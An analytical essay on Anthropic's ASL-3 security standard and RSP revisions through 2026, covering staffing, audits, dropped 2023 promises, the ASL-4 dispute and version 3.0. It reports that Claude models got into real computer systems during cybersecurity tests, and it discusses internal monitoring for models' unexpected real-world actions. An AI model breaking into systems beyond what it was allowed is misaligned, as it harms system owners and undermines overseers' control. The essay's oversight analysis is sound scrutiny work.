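The ASL-3 Security Standard says Anthropic expects to need "roughly 5-10%" of employees dedicated to security and closely related work. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, which Anthropic said fulfilled the commitment.

Anthropic's security staffing, at 5.2% of employees, only just met the 5% threshold. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52 employees, and hiring another 50 people outside security would bring the share below 5%. A fast-growing company therefore has to keep recruiting security staff to stay above the threshold. Anthropic also did not say how many of the 5.2% worked on security itself and how many were in "security-adjacent" roles, a term it left undefined.

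The percentage of staff is a crude measure, since ten excellent engineers can achieve more than thirty mediocre ones, but Anthropic could not easily argue about it afterwards. It was one of the few numbers left in the standard after the 2024 rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" but no longer gives a share of staff.

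Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide project that began in early April 2026, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

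This does not prove that 5.2% was too low in May 2025. Most of the reasons Anthropic gave were new, including the arrival of Mythos, a model valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the large number of AI agents working inside the company. But some of the work looks like a late effort to deal with old exceptions. Anthropic retired "legacy infrastructure configurations" and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. In 2024 it had planned to end standing access to the weights altogether.

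### What auditors checked

The audit criterion in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires only that Anthropic develop plans to audit the design and implementation of its security programme and to share the findings with management. Anthropic does not have to finish an audit before releasing a model, or publish one afterwards.

The policy gives more detail on what Anthropic expected the plans to include. Outsiders would check its threat modelling and risk assessments, and renowned experts who had done well in hacking competitions would regularly attack its systems. Anthropic also expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", the part most relevant to exceptions.

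In such an audit, someone might randomly pick 60 occasions when employees got access to the weights and check that a colleague had approved each one. If 5% of all accesses lacked approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would drop to about 45%. A small audit can therefore detect frequent lapses, though it can easily miss rare ones. A thief would learn very little from the published result.

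Anthropic offered two kinds of evidence in May 2025. The first was a set of certifications and attestations: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These are useful, and SOC 2 Type 2 includes testing whether controls worked over a period of months. But they are general standards that many software companies meet, and none was designed to show whether criminals could steal a frontier model. New controls would also have had little time to build a record for auditors to test.

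Outside auditors examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic said that it incorporates recommendations from outside experts, but it did not name the auditors or describe their findings. A design audit cannot reveal exceptions, because they appear when people start using the system. Anthropic promised further outside review of how effective its measures were but has not published a result.

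Anthropic does not appear to have published a security counterpart to the Deployment Safeguards Report. RSP 2.2 required Anthropic to publish only a summary, and the security chapter in the activation report can reasonably count as one. That chapter is less explicit than the one on misuse, where Anthropic wrote that it believed its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The security chapter does not similarly state that Anthropic believed it was highly protected against theft, so readers have to infer this from the decision to activate the standard.

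The closest thing to a separate report is an appendix of about two pages in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which lists ten notable controls. Some are more precise than anything in the 2025 chapter. For example, staff using privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and stolen credentials should not work from outside approved network locations. The appendix contains no audit results, staffing figure or count of exceptions. Some of the caveats Anthropic redacted from the August edition may well concern exceptions.

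### Re-approval and compliance reviews

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the safeguards, and under RSP 2.2 Anthropic promised to revisit and re-approve them at least once a year. The first re-approval was due by about May 2026.

Anthropic replaced the policy that February. It evidently removed the re-approval clause in that rewrite, because version 3.4 has no such clause and the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention removing one. There is no public sign that Anthropic carried out a re-approval before then.

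The replacement improves on an annual check by being more frequent and more public. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, approved by the same two executives, that covers the safeguards in place and any notable departures from earlier descriptions. But the executives now judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, and no longer have to confirm that each ASL-3 criterion is still met. That confirmation was the step most likely to make somebody ask whether the May 2025 exceptions were still in place.

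The rewritten policy keeps the requirement for a roughly yearly outside review of procedural compliance almost word for word. The requirement dates from October 2024, so two reviews should have taken place or begun by now. Anthropic does not appear to have published a result or named a reviewer. Neither version of the policy requires it to publish the reviews, so they may have taken place without being made public.

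Anthropic has been more open about its own findings, at least once. When it introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It had finished one round of model tests three days late.
- It had changed a test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which was arguably a requirement.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
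- Tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal, and none concerned security. Its policy page has no comparable list for the period when version 2.2 was in force.

The duty to disclose such things has also changed. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic said it "will" periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Version 3.4 says it "may" give public notice when it has confirmed a report that involves a material safety risk. However, staff now have a choice of people to report to, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The rule about departures from earlier Risk Reports may matter more than either promise. Anthropic used a Risk Report to disclose the contractor platforms' missing classifiers, a more serious failure than anything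 on the 2024 list.

### The delayed training run

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside testing organisation's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed, but acknowledged that the April hardening project had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. The tests had not needed an exception from the new controls, because the controls had never been applied to them.

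Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the temporary pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI but said that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing.

Anthropic's public goal is to complete "a strong majority" of its listed general security improvements by 1 July 2027. It explains in its roadmap that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", so it has to get many small things right. That is also the best argument for worrying about exceptions. The goal is realistic but would leave some weak links in place. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of their computing platforms, because it was building more data centres of its own.

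A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), it put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the protection of the new model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

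Amodei was describing a higher standard for a more capable model, so the decision does not mean that the ASL-3 controls had failed. The delay is still a sacrifice, and it is better evidence that Anthropic takes security seriously than another promise to keep improving. RSP 2.2 would have required Anthropic to stop training a model this capable if its security fell short of ASL-3. The 2026 delay was voluntary, and the passage announcing it does not list any controls that must be ready before training starts. If training begins in January, it will start about six months before the deadline for the general security improvements.

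## Promises of 2023 that were dropped or reworded

In May 2025 Anthropic measured its safeguards against version 2.2 of its policy. In its two reports, it therefore did not need to acknowledge falling short of promises from earlier versions that it had already removed. Five of those promises concern ASL-3.

Four of the 2023 promises disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it was replacing detailed safeguards with overall standards, but it named few of the details it was removing. In the new version, it also promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" whenever it changed the policy, but its changelog entry for that version covered only "the most notable changes".

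### Monitoring Anthropic's own use of its models

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to apply automated misuse detection to its own staff. It would log all internal inputs and outputs, including those from red-teaming and training, and keep them for at least 30 days. Staff would monitor the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions", and respond promptly to alarms.

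Anthropic employees can have access to less restricted tools than the products the company sells. A dishonest employee, or a model behaving in unintended ways, could therefore do things inside the company that a customer could not.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this rule with "a combination of access controls and monitoring" for internal use, safety testing and trusted customers. Log retention became one example of a suitable control. Anthropic listed the new rule in the changelog as a clarification, without mentioning that it had dropped the 30-day requirement and the explicit check on the models' own actions.

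Anthropic did not give a specific reason for the change. Cost may have been a better reason than privacy, because models produce enormous amounts of text during training and the 2023 rule covered all of it. Privacy is the usual argument against keeping customers' conversations, but it hardly applies to a company's own experiments.

Anthropic has since returned to the idea of monitoring internal use. Its August 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on the subject, with sections on automated offline monitoring and how well it performs. Anthropic also plans to have AI search central records of critical development work, which it calls "eyes on everything" in version 3.4 of the policy. This plan is more ambitious than the 2023 rule in what it looks for, since it includes training data that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. But it covers "critical" work instead of all internal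 use, and has no minimum retention period.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. These were close to what staff had to look for under the 2023 rule. It is unclear whether that rule would have exposed them sooner, especially as an outside organisation had set up the test environment.

### A cap on queries

The 2023 list of ASL-3 security measures included a limit on "the number of inferences for each set of credentials". An inference is one run of the model, roughly a question and its answer, and credentials are a login or an API key.

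This belongs among measures against theft because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a method called distillation, the rival collects a very large number of the model's answers and trains another model on them.

A cap on daily answers slows copying only if the company can stop one person from opening many accounts. If the cap were 1,000 answers a day, collecting a million would take 1,000 days with one account but two days with 500. The cap would do even less against the weapon-builder Anthropic imagines, who needs only dozens of answers.

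Anthropic said in its October 2024 changelog that it had removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 Security Standard because ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough, but that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". By that reasoning, the ASL-3 standard should have kept some protection, but neither the October 2024 plan nor the ASL-3 criteria in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) mention distillation or a cap.

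Anthropic probably limits how fast customers can send requests anyway, as most companies selling this kind of service do. It also shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning by default, which makes copying harder. Dropping the cap probably added little to the risk from biological weapons, though Anthropic explained this change least well.

### Warning other laboratories

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to take part in a "vulnerability and incident disclosure process with other labs", subject to security and legal constraints. The process would cover red-teaming results, threats to national security and signs that models could copy themselves and spread. The ASL-3 criteria that followed included no equivalent promise, and Anthropic did not mention its removal in the changelog.

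A process for sharing jailbreaks would be useful because a single jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If Anthropic repairs its own classifier and tells nobody, an attacker can use the same method on a competitor's model. Sharing also has risks, since everyone who learns of a working jailbreak can leak it.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to share information were narrower. In its October 2024 plan, it said it was developing a way to share threat intelligence with "relevant partners", whom it did not name. In the policy itself, it promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It also planned to share its confidential list of worrying weapons-related abilities with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The list would help other companies decide what to test for, but would not alert them to a newly discovered weakness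 in their defences.

Anthropic now publishes much more about its risks than it did in 2023, and other laboratories can read it. These publications are unlikely to include a working jailbreak, because that would help attackers. Anthropic may well share such details with other laboratories privately, but version 3.4 does not commit it to doing so.

### Need-to-know limits on training methods

A developer's training methods are worth stealing, as well as its model weights. In 2023 Anthropic promised to limit access to "training techniques and model hyperparameters to a need-to-know basis". Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose for a training run, such as the size of the model. The aim was to keep dangerous models from proliferating. Anthropic also said its goal was to fully compartmentalise access to its code before ASL-3.

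Theft of training methods is harder to stop than theft of weights in one respect, because limits on outgoing data don't help. Several terabytes of weights take time to copy, but a useful description of a training method may fit in a few pages, or in the memory of an employee who leaves for a competitor.

From October 2024, the goal of the ASL-3 Security Standard was to prevent theft of the weights, and the standard no longer had an explicit rule on training methods. Anthropic did not note this change in the changelog, but on the same day it included role-based access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" in its non-binding plan. It seems Anthropic still intended to protect training methods but no longer committed to doing so.

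This probably mattered little for Opus 4. The CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with basic scientific training, who could not afford to train a leading model even with perfect instructions. Rival companies and states could use a stolen method, but the main danger from that is faster AI development.

Secrecy inside a company also makes it harder for employees to criticise safety decisions. Anthropic had to weigh this in July 2026, when it stopped requiring that all regular-clearance staff receive unredacted Risk Reports. At least 200 employees now get the full text, and the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information was sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew.

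### The dispute over ASL-4

The 2023 policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. To make sure that "later" did not come too late, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The detailed version of the promise had two parts:

- a definition of ASL-4 capabilities
- protocols for "warning sign" evaluations, which are tests designed to detect danger before a model reaches the actual threshold

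Both had to be ready before Anthropic continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. A model can improve more than its developers expect during training, so they need to know in advance what should make them stop.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete reported that the company might have abandoned this promise because its latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic employee called the report false, pointed to the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds, and said the company had tested Opus 4 for both before releasing it.

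The CBRN-4 threshold addresses part of the complaint well. A model reaches it if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic gave the more concrete example of a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists that could approximate a world-class state programme with the model's help. Anthropic added the threshold on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before the release.

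AI R&D-4 is a poor answer despite its number, because in version 2.2 Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for a model at that threshold, plus a written case that it had addressed the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. AI R&D-5, which the employee did not mention, was the threshold that required at least ASL-4 security.

The reply also leaves out the warning-sign evaluations, as Obsolete pointed out. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue each time, using the best evidence available, that a model was far enough below a threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. Anthropic published its tests of Opus 4 in the system card, but because the tests and results came out together, readers can't check that the company set the pass mark before seeing the results.

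Anthropic had also not described the ASL-4 safeguards. In version 2.2, it said it planned to add more information about them "in a future update". Whether this broke the 2023 promise depends on what "define ASL-4" meant. The detailed clause covers only capabilities and evaluations, which supports the view that Anthropic kept the promise. But according to a footnote in the same policy, a level refers primarily to "a specific set of safety measures", and by that definition Anthropic had not defined ASL-4.

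Anthropic's disclosure of the change was also disputed. As early as October 2024, a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about version 2.0, suspected that the requirement had been dropped. Anthropic's changelog entry for that version does not mention it. In the entry for version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic openly stated that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. Its policy page, which more people are likely to read than the changelog, described the replacement but not the withdrawal. Obsolete updated its article to say that a marked-up PDF linked from that page did discuss the change.

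Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, which is true. A model could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at biology, and calling it an "ASL-4 model" would obscure the difference. Instead, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it.

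The new promise let Anthropic finish describing the safeguards just before it needed them, instead of giving everyone a full level of warning as the old one had. The argument about levels does not justify the shorter notice, because Anthropic could have dropped the levels and still promised to describe the tests and safeguards for each threshold well in advance. Obsolete was right that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise, although by then the company had done part of the promised work.

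### Specific rules and general goals

Anthropic generally defends such changes by arguing that specific rules age badly. Its best examples are two rules for testing models. The 2023 policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It also required a precise safety margin between a model and the threshold, which the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic extended the argument to safeguards, calling lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid".

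*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and the discussion below it present the critics' case from October 2024. The post agreed that exact safeguards were hard to choose in advance, but applied what safety researchers call the LeCun test, which asks whether a policy would still make a company safe if its leaders did not take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses such risks. A general goal fails the test if those same leaders decide whether they have met it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

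The critic also noticed that Anthropic had not kept a 2023 promise to publish a fuller list of its implemented ASL-3 security measures once RAND's report on securing model weights came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list. The closest it came was the seventeen groups of controls in its October 2024 plan. Anthropic said that many of them were already in place, but did not say which ones.

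Someone from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. The critic agreed that the new policy was vaguer and that its ASL-3 rules on misuse were weaker, but thought the security rules had always been vague.

Another participant replied that the new security standard was more specific where it mattered most, because it identified the attackers Anthropic had to stop and gave more detail on how to check the defences. This persuaded the critic, who concluded that committing to particular measures would waste resources when nobody knew which would work best. The critic now preferred general commitments, but thought strong ones would need outside auditors.

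An Anthropic employee answered that no outside organisation could currently do such an audit. A member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called it misleading to suggest that nobody could do anything useful. METR was short of staff, but the bigger obstacle was the companies' reluctance to share access and information. Reviewing a draft policy or working through a checklist would take little work.

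The two sides therefore had similar general goals but disagreed about whether independent checking was possible. The list of attackers had helped change the critic's mind, but Anthropic narrowed it in May 2025 and dropped it in 2026.

The five dropped promises only partly support the argument that detailed commitments go out of date. The cap on queries may have aged badly, or may never have been much use. Keeping logs has aged well, since Anthropic later reintroduced 30 days of retention for customers of its most capable models and expanded its records of internal work. The promise to warn other laboratories named no technology, number or method that could go out of date, and the need-to-know rule named almost none. Anthropic probably did not remove either of these two for being too detailed.

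### What version 3.0 did to the ASL-3 Standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds a roadmap of public goals. Anthropic has revised the policy four times, and version 3.4 of 8 July appears to be the latest. The changelog entries for those revisions list no changes to the ASL-3 protections.

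| Subject | Status in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | Commitment to keep them at least as robust as the "initial Constitutional Classifiers" |
| Exemptions, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence | Commitment to maintain or improve them, without the old criteria |
| Security controls | Commitment to maintain "a number of noteworthy" controls |
| Overall protection against misuse and theft by individuals and small teams | Recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee |
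| Red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | Roadmap goal, completed in October 2026 |
| Central records of AI development | Roadmap goal |
| Security against the most capable states | Recommendation to the industry |
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Commitment only in certain competitive situations |

The remaining commitment is to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections, which makes the protections Anthropic had already built the minimum, gaps included. Anthropic can keep this commitment with classifiers that cover only biological weapons, as long as the classifiers don't get worse. A critic could argue under version 2.2 that a gap violated one of the eleven criteria, but under version 3.4 the critic has to show that protection has declined.

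Even that could be difficult, because Anthropic does not say which classifiers count as the "initial" ones. It probably means those it released with Opus 4, which were smaller and refused less than the research prototype.

Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite did not lower any existing protection, and point out that the old promises were less firm than they looked. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception, saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. The promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections has no such exception.

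Anthropic has made its commitment to pause much narrower. It now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases it may pause but has not promised to. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

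Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view the new policy more favourably. They thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise Anthropic would not follow. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting.

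The roadmap goals are not binding either, but some have dates that outsiders can check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the red-teaming goal was due on 1 January 2027 and the company completed it on 6 October 2026. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals easier merely because it cannot meet them.

The rewrite also ended the argument about ASL-4. Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe protections it already has, so it no longer plans to define a higher level.

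In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a success. It said that the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that the standard "did prove feasible" at a reasonable cost and without help from other companies. It called the May 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report" that had improved its own understanding and its communication with the public. The failures it discussed were the ambiguity of its thresholds and the slowness of governments, and it did not revisit the gaps it had admitted in 2025.

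The claim that the standard was feasible is true of the version in force at the release, after Anthropic had removed the five promises and excluded employees with access to the weights. It is weaker evidence that the company could have met the version it published in 2023. The biology classifiers were also still off on the contractor platforms at the time of the announcement.
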